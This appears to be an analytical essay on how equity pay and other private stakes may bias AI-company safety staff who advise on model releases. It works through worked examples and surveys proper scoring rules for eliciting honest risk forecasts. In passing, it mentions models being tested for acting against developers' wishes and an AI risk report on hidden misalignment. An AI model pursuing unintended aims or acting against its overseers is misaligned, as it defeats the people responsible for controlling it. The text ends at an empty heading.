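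Cole and colleagues also relaxed limited liability by giving some officers, at the start of a session, 200 rupees that they could lose through bad decisions. These officers were slightly more conservative, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Sharing losses had less effect here than the theory suggests, although the sum at risk was small and officers in real jobs have more to lose.

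Officers differed widely in how much they read. When reading was free, an officer at the 75th percentile of effort looked at about 45 per cent more of each file than one at the 25th. Moving from the basic scheme to penalties raised reading by only about 8 per cent. But personality had little influence on how officers responded to pay, so a careful adviser won't necessarily resist a bad incentive.

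### From loans and shares to rare, severe harms

One in six of the loans in the experiment had gone bad, and more than nine in ten defaults on loans of this kind appear within five months. Advisers on rarer dangers, and the people who check their estimates, may work for years without seeing a single failure.

Suppose a product gains the firm 1 if it works and loses it 999 if it fails, so the threshold for release is a 99.9 per cent chance of success. The evidence supports a chance of 99.8 per cent, which gives release an expected loss of 1. An adviser inflates the odds by the same factor as before, about 2.7, and honestly reports 99.925 per cent. The firm then expects to gain 0.25 and releases the product. The adviser's error is about an eighth of a percentage point, which few reviewers would think worth disputing.

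The firm would need a very long time to detect this distortion from the results of its releases. In the earlier example, where the adviser said 80 per cent and the true figure was 60, the firm would need about 29 comparable releases on average to get evidence favouring the true figure by 20 to 1. Here it would need about 4,200. A bank could find such a distortion in its own accounts within a year, but here it could go undetected for as long as the organisation exists.

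Private records would also help less. The analysts' e-mails were revealing because "disaster" plainly contradicts "buy". An adviser who writes 99.925 per cent in a report and tells a friend "probably fine, a bit worried" has not contradicted the report.

Concern for reputation can make an adviser more cautious. If employers expect 999 products in 1,000 to work, one failure is devastating for an adviser's reputation, and an adviser who cares only about reputation has a ratio of 999, the same as the firm's in this example. The fear of failure can grow in proportion to how rare failures are, but not to how severe they are, because a failure that costs ten times as much does not do ten times the damage to a career.

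Advisers may resist private payoffs more strongly when bad advice could do more harm, but these studies barely tested this. The loan officers were judging old applications and knew that their mistakes wouldn't hurt any borrower or bank, and Merrill's analysts put other people's savings at risk, not their lives. An adviser who thought that people could die might resist a bonus that easily swayed the loan officers and analysts, but would also have a stronger motive to believe that the product was safe.

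## Do safety teams inside AI companies face this conflict?

AI companies ask their own employees for advice about rare and severe harms. An internal safety team tests a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for signs that it might act against its developers' wishes. The company then decides whether to release the model. Many of the employees who advise it own shares, so the decision affects their wealth.

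### Who advises and who decides

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks of new models and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone acting for him then decides whether a model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). A committee of the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

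Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out a similar division of work in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under the April version, internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any release that depends on it should go ahead. They normally tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints most of the directors, after deciding. The board and the Trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning that other companies' models already pose much of the danger.

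Anthropic (2026) lists three later versions of the policy, the latest in force since 8 July. Stokel-Walker could not tell from the company's IPO prospectus who would decide whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board.

Like the adviser in Good's example, the experts who draft these assessments know the most about the risk, but someone else decides. The Responsible Scaling Officer is an exception, because that person both oversees the advice and shares in the decision.

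Good wanted the firm to take only probabilities from its adviser and supply the values itself. Anthropic's procedure partly allows this. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company can use a Risk Report to signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. Its experts can therefore report a high risk without recommending a hold. But the headline claims in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) are in words, not numbers. One is that severe hidden misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is "very unlikely" in the models covered. A decision-maker cannot compare "very unlikely" with a numerical threshold. Many people would call both a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster very unlikely, but if release needs a 99.9 per cent chance of success, the first is far too high and the second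 is acceptable.

### What the flotation did to employees' holdings

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. That day, in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo expected many employees to become millionaires, if not billionaires.

On the first day of trading, current and former Anthropic employees, consultants, officers and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). At $88.30, the closing price on the second day, those shares were worth about $27.8 billion. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees (Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026), so this comes to roughly $5.6 million per employee. That is only a rough guide to a typical holding, because former employees and consultants own some of these shares, people who joined early probably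 own far more than recent recruits, and the figure leaves out shares that employees could not yet sell.

Lock-up agreements, under which holders promise not to sell for a set time, cover the rest. Up to 303 million shares can be sold from 15 December and about 1.3 billion in total by 2 February, including outside investors' shares. A further 1.7 billion can be sold shortly after the company publishes its results for 2026.

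Anthropic had already arranged for current and former employees to sell $5 billion to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, according to the investment research firm Sacra. Investors valued the company at $380 billion that month, and at $88.30 a share in November it was worth about $1.18 trillion. An employee who kept the same percentage of the company would have roughly three times as much at stake in November, although new share issues will have reduced that percentage. The flotation also let employees sell about five times as much on a single day as the February offer had.

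These figures cover the whole workforce and don't separate out safety staff. Google DeepMind's staff are in a different position because the company belongs to Alphabet, whose share price also depends on search advertising and other businesses. A single model will usually move Alphabet's shares by a smaller percentage than those of a company that sells little else.

### The argument against paying evaluators in shares

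*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, an online essay from 2024, argues that paying risk evaluators in equity creates an extreme conflict of interest and that companies should pay them in cash instead. Its argument that equity creates this conflict has several steps, some stronger than others.

The essay starts from the claim that nearly all AI company staff, including those who judge whether new models are safe to build and release, receive a substantial part of their pay in equity. It gives no figures, but the sums at Anthropic fit the claim for staff in general. Anthropic treats share ownership as a problem when choosing outside reviewers for its Risk Reports. The April policy bars the reviewers, and anyone above them in their organisation, from having a financial interest in the company, but it has no such rule for the employees who draft the reports.

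The essay also argues that the equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models. This is hard to dispute if the company stopped permanently, since investors are paying largely for models that do not exist yet. An adviser, though, usually has to judge a single model. Holding it back may cost the company some months of sales, but it protects the share price if the model would have failed badly. The essay counts the loss to the adviser's shares when a hold is mistaken but leaves out the gain when it is justified.

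It concludes that nearly everyone whose job is to warn of danger risks losing a huge sum by doing so. The size of the risk depends on the adviser's influence. Suppose an adviser has $5 million in shares and a hold would cut the share price by 2 per cent, costing the adviser $100,000. If the company follows advice to hold only one time in ten, the expected loss from giving it is $10,000. Annoying a manager may cost the adviser a promotion worth $50,000 whether or not the company listens. An adviser with little influence can therefore have more to lose from annoying a manager than from a fall in the share price.

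### Good's test with shares alone

Suppose the adviser's only personal stake is the $5 million in shares. A successful release would raise the share price by 1 per cent and a failed one would cut it by 3 per cent, so the adviser would gain $50,000 or lose $150,000. The loss is three times the gain, the same ratio as for the shareholders, so ordinary shares create little conflict between the adviser and the shareholders, however many the adviser owns.

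But the adviser then shares the shareholders' indifference to losses that fall on other people. In an invented case on the scale the essay discusses, a company is worth $1.2 trillion. A successful release adds 10 per cent to its value, while a disaster makes its shares worthless and costs outsiders $120 trillion, about a year of the world's economic output. The shareholders' ratio of loss to gain is 1.2/0.12, or 10, so an adviser who cares only about shares will recommend release with up to a 9 per cent chance of disaster. Counting outsiders' losses raises the ratio to about 1,010 and lowers the highest acceptable chance of disaster to about 0.1 per cent.

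The size of the gap depends on what outsiders stand to gain. If success were also worth $1.2 trillion to them, the public ratio would fall to about 92, and the acceptable chance of disaster would rise to 1.1 per cent. That is still about an eighth of what the shareholders would accept.

Advisers could also die in a disaster. Suppose the adviser with $5 million in shares values their own and their close family's survival at $20 million. Success brings a gain of $0.5 million and disaster a loss of $25 million. The loss is 50 times the gain, so the adviser will accept up to a 2 per cent chance of disaster instead of 9. Self-preservation closes much of the gap, but only for disasters that would reach the adviser, which a cyberattack on hospitals in another country would not. It also gives no reason for caution if the adviser thinks a rival would soon cause the same disaster anyway.

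### When the firm's aims include the public

So far "the firm" has meant its shareholders, but Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance their financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. OpenAI's commercial arm is also a public benefit corporation.

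A duty to balance interests does not fix how much weight each should have. In the running example, success brings the firm 100, and failure costs it 300 and outsiders 1,200. The firm's threshold rises with the share of outsiders' losses that it counts:

| Share of outsiders' losses that the firm counts | Firm's loss-to-gain ratio | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.75 |
| A quarter | 6 | 0.86 |
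| Half | 9 | 0.90 |
| All | 15 | 0.94 |

An adviser whose only stake is shares has a threshold of 0.75. Judged by the firm's declared aims, that adviser is too quick to recommend release unless the firm gives no weight to outsiders' losses. Good's original adviser, who feared losing a job and had a threshold of 0.90, would suit a firm that counted half of those losses.

Anthropic's filing doesn't make clear how much weight the company gives outsiders in practice. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the company was trying to sound as normal as possible to investors, and that it was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the company's real threshold for release is higher than the filing suggests, and its conflict with an adviser who thinks only about the share price is greater.

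### Other pressures on the adviser

Safety staff have influence at stake as well as shares. Colleagues may stop inviting someone who keeps urging a hold to important meetings, which acts like the hold penalty in the earlier example. Anthropic promises to protect employees who report breaches of its safety policy, and has a separate policy against retaliation. But an adviser who argues for a hold is usually giving an opinion about risk, not reporting a breach, and a rule against retaliation will not help if colleagues just give the adviser's opinion less weight next time.

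Fear of blame pushes safety teams in the other direction, toward advising against release, because journalists and investigators will want to know who judged the model safe after a serious incident. Concern for the people an incident would harm also raises the teams' threshold for recommending release.

Hopes of future work can push an adviser toward or against recommending a release. An adviser who wants a job at another AI company may not want a reputation for blocking launches, while one who hopes to work for a regulator may benefit from that reputation.

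The table uses invented numbers to show how these pressures change the conflict. The adviser's shares gain 10 from a success and lose 30 from a failure. The last two columns compare the adviser first with the shareholders, whose threshold is 0.75, and then with a firm whose declared aims count half of outsiders' losses. That firm's threshold is 0.90.

| What affects the adviser (illustrative) | Ratio | Threshold | Compared with shareholders | Compared with declared aims |
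|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares only | 30/10 = 3 | 0.75 | No conflict | Over-eager |
| Shares, and loses 10 for urging a hold | 20/20 = 1 | 0.50 | Over-eager | Over-eager |
| Shares, and loses 30 in blame for a failure | 60/10 = 6 | 0.86 | Over-cautious | Over-eager |
| Shares, and feels harm to others as a loss of 100 | 130/10 = 13 | 0.93 | Over-cautious | Over-cautious |
| Shares, and a hold costs 5 in future work | 25/15 = 1.7 | 0.63 | Over-eager | Over-eager |
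| Shares, and a hold earns 5 in future work | 35/5 = 7 | 0.88 | Over-cautious | Over-eager |
| Shares, sidelining, blame and concern for others | 150/20 = 7.5 | 0.88 | Over-cautious | Over-eager |

Shareholders would be right, by their own standard, to complain that the adviser in the last row is too timid, and people who take the company's mission seriously would be right, by theirs, to complain that the same adviser is too willing to release. Different numbers would give different answers, and nobody has measured these payoffs for real safety staff.

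### Why the size of the holding matters after all

The number of shares made no difference when shares were the adviser's only stake. When the adviser also has other concerns, a larger holding brings the adviser's ratio closer to the shareholders', as the 5 per cent holding did in the earlier example.

If the adviser in the last row of the table had no shares but the same sidelining, blame and concern, the ratio would be 120/10, or 12, and the threshold would be 0.92. The shares in the table lower the threshold to 0.88. Tripling their value lowers the ratio to 210/40, or 5.25, and the threshold to 0.84. At ten times the value, the threshold is 0.79, close to the shareholders' 0.75. Anthropic's rise in value between February and November could therefore have made its advisers think more like shareholders even if their characters and opinions stayed the same.

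Being able to sell shares can reduce this conflict or make it worse, depending on when the adviser sells. An adviser who sells every share before assessing a model returns to a threshold of 0.92. This works only for shares the adviser owns outright, because unvested shares still tie the adviser to the company.

Selling after a launch has the opposite effect. Suppose an adviser whose only stake is shares plans to sell half of them soon after the launch, at a price that already assumes success. If the model works, the whole holding gains 10. If it later fails, the half already sold has gained 5 and the other half loses 15, a net loss of 10. The ratio of loss to gain is then 1, and the threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.50. US law forbids employees to trade on important information that the public lacks. This should stop an adviser who knows of a specific danger from selling, but not one who has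 avoided finding out or who sells on dates fixed long in advance.

Selling shares can also make an employee less cautious if all their wealth was in one company. The flotation let employees spread their money, which made them less vulnerable to a failure.

Employees' shares also affect who controls the company. Anthropic's filing describes a special class of share for employees other than the founders, which carries votes on limited matters but no right to profits. By Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so people with a large personal stake in the share price have some power over a body that is supposed to have no such stake.

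### What staff have said

Nolan spoke to three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. Former employees who agree to talk to a reporter may be less happy than those who don't. A weaker safety culture would fit several of the pressures in the table, including sidelining, larger shareholdings, and new staff who worry less about AI.

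Strain in a company's culture also doesn't show that advisers gave bad release advice. Showing that a private stake had changed an adviser's threshold would require a case in which the adviser thought a model too risky by the company's own standard but recommended release anyway. Regulators had private e-mails that came close to this kind of evidence about analysts at Merrill Lynch.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly agreed with a colleague who had resigned over the dangers of AI, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Unlike Merrill's analysts, Hubinger shared his pessimistic view in public while still working for the company, so whatever he had at stake did not stop him from speaking.

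We can learn about his beliefs from his statement, but much less about his threshold. A person can think that AI is very dangerous, stay at the company because its rivals seem worse, and recommend releasing the next model for the same reason.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The colleague was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, and described worries about unsafe development practices and a tendency to underestimate what AI can do (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He told Axios that he had left two months before his stock options would have vested (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, 2026). On the day of the flotation he spoke to demonstrators outside the company's headquarters.

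The timing of Coxon's resignation makes it more informative than an ordinary one. His options would have vested in early November, shortly before the shares began trading, so he could have worked for two more months, collected them and then said the same things. Leaving when he did suggests that, for at least one researcher, concern about AI outweighed a substantial financial reward.

Conclusions about advisers are harder to draw from Coxon's case, because the reports describe him as a researcher and do not establish that he advised on releases. He was also choosing whether to stay or leave, while an adviser chooses whether to recommend a release or a hold. A person might leave because the company kept rejecting advice to hold, or because nobody asked for advice.

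People who kept quiet to protect their shares would not make the news. If 1 adviser in 100 would give up unvested options to speak out, the public would hear only about that one. The resignation shows that equity doesn't silence everyone, but not how many people it does silence.

Resignations can also change the advice a company receives. If the most worried people leave, those who remain will on average have lower thresholds for release or more confidence in the models, even if nobody has changed their mind. Unvested options can therefore improve a company's advice by keeping cautious people in their jobs, but they also give those people a reason to be less cautious.

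### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic went public, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused general release of new frontier models, the most capable kind, until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

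The announcement is good evidence that a newly listed AI company will bear some cost for safety. It is weaker evidence about the company's threshold, because a delay is much easier to justify than a permanent hold. Suppose a delay costs the firm c and raises the probability of success by d, and the firm will release the model either way. Since each rise in probability is worth (V + L) times its size, the delay pays when

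d > c/(V + L).

With V = 100, L = 300 and c = 4, the firm should wait if doing so raises the chance of success by more than 1 percentage point. If outsiders' losses are counted too, the threshold falls to a quarter of a point. Even an adviser who cared only about the share price would recommend many delays, so recommending one is weak evidence that an adviser cares about the public.

The announcement also shows what the chief executive decided, not what his advisers recommended. They may have pressed for the delay against his first instincts, which would show that people with valuable shares can still argue for caution. Amodei may instead have decided first and found his staff relieved to agree. Or some of them may have wanted a longer delay and settled for six weeks. The announcement is consistent with all three possibilities, though each would imply something very different about the advisers'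 thresholds.

### Are safety staff chosen for motives that outweigh money?

Many people who work on AI safety could earn a good living elsewhere and chose the field because they feared a catastrophe. According to Nolan, most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. If companies recruit safety staff from such people, the table row that includes concern for others describes those staff better than the row with shares alone.

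Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, gave an unusually detailed account of such motives in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, when he joined Anthropic in November 2025. He took the job because he thought it might be the best way for him to help the arrival of advanced AI go well. He thought he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at the company. He also recognised that equity could make him less inclined to push for things that would hurt the company commercially, so he aimed to keep his spending and financial commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose their value. In the table's terms, he was trying to reduce the weight of the shares relative to his other concerns. He accepted that some risk of distortion remained. He works on Claude's character, not on release advice.

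Employees selected for their concern about AI will not necessarily set a high threshold for release, because they have also decided that working for an AI company is acceptable. Carlsmith's tentative view was that Anthropic does more good than harm. Someone equally afraid of AI who thought Anthropic does more harm than good would be less likely to apply. Recruitment therefore favours people who worry about AI and also believe that a careful company should build it.

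For such people, concern about catastrophe can be a reason to release. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could be less safe as a result. Suppose an adviser accepts this and believes that a rival will cause the same harm if Anthropic doesn't release. The adviser then feels the loss of 100 for the victims either way, so it no longer affects the comparison. If the adviser also thinks that a successful release will strengthen the more careful company, and values that at 20, the ratio is 30/(10 + 20), or 1. The threshold falls from 0.93 to 0.50, although the adviser cares as much about the victims as before.

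The effect of selection has probably weakened as Anthropic has grown to more than 5,000 people. Early employees, whom it affected most, probably also own the most shares. It is unclear whether selection or shareholdings matter more, since a very rich employee may care less about the next million dollars than a recent recruit does about the first.

Good motives also offer little protection against a distorted belief. In the experiment with Indian loan officers, those paid a bonus for every approval gave applicants better ratings, even though the ratings did not affect their pay. Suppose a safety adviser's concern for others sets the probability of success required for release at 0.93 (odds of about 13 to 1), and the evidence supports a probability of 0.88 (about 7 to 1). An accurate adviser would recommend a hold. If hope of success has inflated the odds by a factor of 2.7, as in the earlier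 example, the adviser will put the probability at 0.95 and recommend release, while sincerely applying a stricter standard than the firm's.

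## Can a payment rule make honest advice the adviser's best choice?

A firm that knows which way its adviser is biased can try to correct the bias through pay. The over-eager adviser gains 2 from a success and loses 1 from a failure, a loss-to-gain ratio of 0.5, while the firm's ratio is 3. If the firm adds a penalty of 5 for a failed release, the adviser's loss rises to 6. The adviser's ratio is then 6/2, or 3, the same as the firm's, so both have a threshold of 0.75.

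The firm has to know v and l to set this penalty. If the adviser secretly gains 3 from a success, the same penalty leaves a ratio of 2 and a threshold of 0.67. The right penalty also depends on the product. If a product's failure would cost the firm 1,900, the firm's ratio is 19 and the penalty would have to be 37.

### Adding a share of the result

If the firm pays the adviser a share of its result, the payment adjusts automatically to each product, and the firm can offer the share without knowing the adviser's private payoffs. With a share s, the adviser's ratio is (l + sL)/(v + sV), as before. The table applies this formula to the over-eager adviser, assuming that all values of p are equally likely and that the adviser actually bears a share of the losses.

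| Share of the firm's result | Adviser's ratio | Threshold | Average cost of bad advice | Firm's average gain after paying the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.33 | 34.7 | −22.2 |
| 1% | 1.33 | 0.57 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| 6% | 2.38 | 0.70 | 0.4 | 11.3 |
| 10% | 2.58 | 0.72 | 0.2 | 11.1 |

Giving the adviser the first 1 per cent of the profits removes about four fifths of the cost of bad advice. The adviser's threshold never quite reaches 0.75, because the private payoffs still affect the adviser's choice however large the share is. The firm does best with a share of about 6 per cent. Beyond that, each increase in the share costs the firm more than the improvement in the advice is worth.

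### Paying for accurate probabilities

Good's remedy is to ask the adviser only for a probability, so the firm needs a way to reward accurate ones. The obvious rule is to pay the adviser q if the product works and 1 − q if it fails, where q is the reported probability of success. But under this rule, an adviser who believes the probability is 0.60 expects to earn 0.52 by reporting 0.60 and 0.60 by reporting 1, so the adviser claims certainty instead of reporting honestly.

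Good's 1951 lecture offered a better formula, based on logarithms. The adviser receives a × log q if the product works and a × log(1 − q) if it fails, plus a fixed sum to keep the payments positive. An adviser who believes p expects, apart from the fixed sum,

a × [p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)].

Under a logarithmic payment rule, an adviser who believes a probability is p but reports q expects a payment of a[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]. This is largest when p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is true only when q = p, so the adviser does best by reporting honestly. With a = 10, an adviser who believes the probability is 0.60 expects −6.73 from reporting 0.60 and −7.78 from reporting 0.80.

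A formula of this kind is a scoring rule, and statisticians call it proper if no report has a higher expected payment than the honest one. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the general recipe for proper rules. The firm chooses any curve G that bends upwards as q goes from 0 to 1, and draws its tangent at the reported q. It pays the adviser the tangent's height at 1 if the product works, and its height at 0 if the product fails. The adviser's expected payment is then the tangent's height at p. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except where the two touch, so the adviser does best by reporting q = p.

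Choosing G = kq² gives a simple rule that pays the adviser k(2q − q²) after a success and −kq² after a failure. An honest adviser expects to receive kp², and a false report lowers that expected payment by k(p − q)².

### Why a stake in the decision spoils the score

These rules assume that the forecaster cares only about the score. The over-eager adviser also wants a release, and the firm will release if the reported probability is above 0.75.

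Suppose the adviser believes the probability is 0.60. A release is worth 0.80 to this adviser, and overstating the probability by 0.15 costs 0.0225k. The adviser gains by lying unless k is above about 36. At a belief of 0.74, a release is worth 1.22 and the necessary lie costs only 0.0001k, so k would have to be above 12,200. No finite k is large enough for every belief, because the cost of the lie approaches zero as p approaches the threshold, while the value of a release does not.

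A large score still limits the damage. With k = 100, the adviser exaggerates only when p is between about 0.65 and 0.75, where a wrong decision costs the firm least. The average cost of bad advice falls from 34.7 to about 1.9.

### Boutilier's compensation rule

Boutilier removes the remaining temptation by subtracting it. The firm works out what the adviser privately gains or loses from the decision it took, given what then happened, and pays

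a proper score for the report − the adviser's private benefit.

The payment equals a proper score minus the adviser's private benefit. The adviser also keeps that benefit, so their total payoff is the proper score. Boutilier proves that a payment rule makes honesty an optimal choice if and only if it has this form. If G bends upwards everywhere, honesty is the only optimal choice.

Good's over-cautious adviser gains 1 from a success and loses 9 from a failure, so the firm deducts 1 from the score after a successful release and adds 9 after a failed one. This in effect insures the adviser against the damage to reputation. The table shows how this works for a product with a 0.85 chance of success, using the quadratic score with k = 10.

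| Adviser's report | Firm's decision | Expected score | Expected private benefit | Total with the score alone | Total with the compensation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 (honest) | Release | 7.23 | −0.50 | 6.73 | 7.23 |
| 0.74 | Hold | 7.10 | 0 | 7.10 | 7.10 |

With the score alone, the adviser lowers the report to 0.74 so that the release is held, but with the compensation rule, the adviser reports truthfully.

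The adviser must also be willing to take part. An over-eager adviser who expects the firm to release anyway might prefer to give no forecast and still benefit from the release. Boutilier's stricter test therefore requires that an honest adviser expect to gain at least as much under the scheme as from his or her favourite decision without it. The quadratic score passes this test for the over-eager adviser when k is at least 2.25, while k = 1 is enough for the over-cautious one. Because the payments can grow very large when an adviser has a lot at stake, Boutilier suggests consulting people whose interests already fit the firm's, people with small stakes, or employees whom the firm can require to give a forecast.

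The firm does not have to reveal its threshold. It can announce the score and promise to deduct whatever private benefit the adviser gets from its decision. The adviser then has no reason to guess what the firm will do.

### When the firm knows the private benefit only roughly

An employer can look up an adviser's bonus but can only estimate how much the adviser would mind being embarrassed. The conference version of the paper, *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2012), uses an example close to Good's, in which a chief strategy officer asks a division head how likely a new product is to be in high demand before deciding whether to fund its development. The division head gains influence if the project goes ahead and loses it if the product fails. Boutilier argues that it would be "unheard of" for the officer to have no rough idea of those benefits.

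The firm can limit the adviser's gain from lying even if it knows the adviser's private payoffs only roughly. Suppose it knows each payoff to within a range of width δ and uses some figure from each range in the rule. The adviser can then gain at most 2δ by lying. If the firm picks the same point in every range, such as the midpoint, the limit falls to δ.

Since a false report lowers the adviser's score by k(p − q)², this also limits the size of the lie. With δ = 0.5, k = 100 and midpoints throughout, the adviser will shade the report by at most 0.07. Shading matters only for products within that distance of the threshold, and if all values of p are equally likely, shading costs the firm at most about 1 per invention. A firm that cannot narrow its estimate of the adviser's motives can get the same protection by raising k.

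### The missing outcome

Boutilier's rule works only if the outcome can be observed whatever the firm decides. This condition is met in another of his examples, where a mayor asks a weather forecaster about rain before choosing between the town park and a banquet hall that belongs to the forecaster's relative. Everyone will see whether it rains, whichever venue the mayor chooses. But when a firm holds back an invention, there is no outcome to compare the forecast with.

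Paying an adviser only for the forecast about the chosen option can give even an adviser with no private stake a reason to steer the decision. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The last forecaster inherits a forecast that gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a two-fifths chance, and earns a quadratic score for improving it. This forecaster agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third. If the forecaster reports honestly, the company chooses wind and the forecaster earns nothing, because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the forecaster falsely says that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the forecaster expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

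Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that the difficulty is general. If the firm always takes the action that looks best, no payment rule can strictly reward honesty about every action. They also proved that a rule treating all outcomes alike, as Good's logarithmic rule does, cannot guarantee honesty even about the action the firm takes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats their example, in which one project has a 0.50 chance of success and another has a 0.25 chance. Under the logarithmic rule with a = 1, an honest adviser sends the firm to the better project and expects −0.69. An adviser who says the better project has only a 0.20 chance sends the firm to the worse one and expects −0.56, because the worse project's failure is easier to predict.

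*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) shows that the firm can always construct a rule that makes honesty about every action the adviser's only best choice, provided it gives every action some chance of being chosen, even those it would rather not take. The rule divides the adviser's score by the probability of the action taken. If the firm takes an action that had a one-in-a-hundred chance of being chosen, the adviser receives a hundred times the usual score, so on average accuracy about that action pays as much as if the firm always took it. Chen and colleagues later proved that choosing randomly among all the actions is always necessary with a market of forecasters, and that with a single adviser it is necessary for all but rare, exceptional forecasts.

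For a dangerous product, this means sometimes releasing it after the adviser has warned against it. If the adviser honestly reports a 10 per cent chance of failure for the earlier product, with its gain of 1 and loss of 999, the firm expects to lose 99 from a release. A lottery that releases one such product in a thousand loses only about 0.1 on average, but the firm must actually release the product when the lottery selects it, and must multiply the adviser's score by a thousand. A smaller chance of release makes the lottery safer but the payments larger. Hudson points out that people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random.

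A firm that wants only the right recommendation can avoid the lottery by paying a fixed fee for a hold. With the quadratic score, k = 10 and private benefits already cancelled, the right fee is 10 × 0.75², or 5.63. An adviser who believes 0.60 takes the fee, because claiming 0.75 to get a release would pay only 3.38 on average. One who believes 0.85 expects 7.23 from a release and recommends it. But the fee is the same whether the adviser believes 0.60 or 0.10, so the adviser has no reason to reveal which. The firm would want to know the adviser's belief if it were deciding whether to repair the product or abandon it.

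### Giving or selling the adviser shares in the project

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study how to pay an adviser whose recommendation the firm always follows. They prove that, leaving aside edge cases, any payment rule that rewards both an honest recommendation and an honest forecast of its result amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the firm's project. Each share pays in proportion to what the project is worth to the firm.

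A single free share is enough to make the adviser want the best decision. To learn how good that decision is, the firm can sell more shares at rising prices. Suppose it offers a hundred lots, each a 0.01 per cent share of the project. It prices the first as if the whole project were worth 1, the second as if it were worth 2, and so on up to 100. An adviser who thinks an invention has a 0.85 chance of success values the project at 40 and buys lots until the price reaches that level, which reveals the valuation to the firm. The prices must not depend on which action the adviser recommends, or the adviser would favour the action with the cheaper shares.

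According to Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem, a rule can strictly reward the adviser only for recommending the chosen action and stating its expected value. If the firm also pays for accuracy about the details, the adviser will recommend actions whose details are easy to predict. In their example, the best action has m equally likely outcomes, and another action is certain to have a bad outcome. If the firm bases the payment on the Brier score, an honest adviser expects 1/m for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one, so with four possible outcomes the bad action pays four times as much.

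In Good's example the restriction does no harm, because the firm knows V and L and can calculate the probability of 0.85 from the expected value of 40. The restriction matters when failures come in different sizes. If success earns 100, a 15 per cent chance of losing 300 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 5,900 both give an expected value of 40. A firm that would survive the first loss but not the second will want to know which it faces, and an adviser whose shares pay in proportion to money has no reason to say.

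Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the adviser has no private stake, while Boutilier assumes that the firm always sees the outcome. In Good's case the firm can combine the two ideas. It first cancels the private payoffs, as Boutilier proposes, and then gives the adviser a share s of its own payoffs. The adviser's ratio is then sL/sV, which equals the firm's ratio for any share, however small. If the firm slightly underestimates v, so that a private gain of 0.2 remains, a 1 per cent share gives a ratio of 3/1.2, or 2.5, and a threshold of 0.71, compared with 0.57 for the same share without any cancelling.

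A very small share may not pay for the adviser's work, though. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, advisers must spend effort to learn anything, and the firm doesn't know what they could learn or how much effort it would take. To limit the worst shortfall from the ideal result, the firm should pay each of n advisers 1/(n + 1) of the profit, so a single adviser would get half. A firm that knows the research takes little effort can offer much less. The paper also warns against pay that rises faster than profit, because it can lead an adviser to prefer a gamble to a safer project with a higher expected value.

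When there are several advisers, Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the firm should not let any of them sell its shares short, or bet that the project will do badly. An adviser who has done so wants a release only when p is below 0.75, the opposite of what the firm wants, and can help bring about the failure by recommending the release. Short-selling is useful in an ordinary prediction market because it lets pessimists correct the price, but traders there cannot influence the events they bet on.

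### Setting two forecasters against each other

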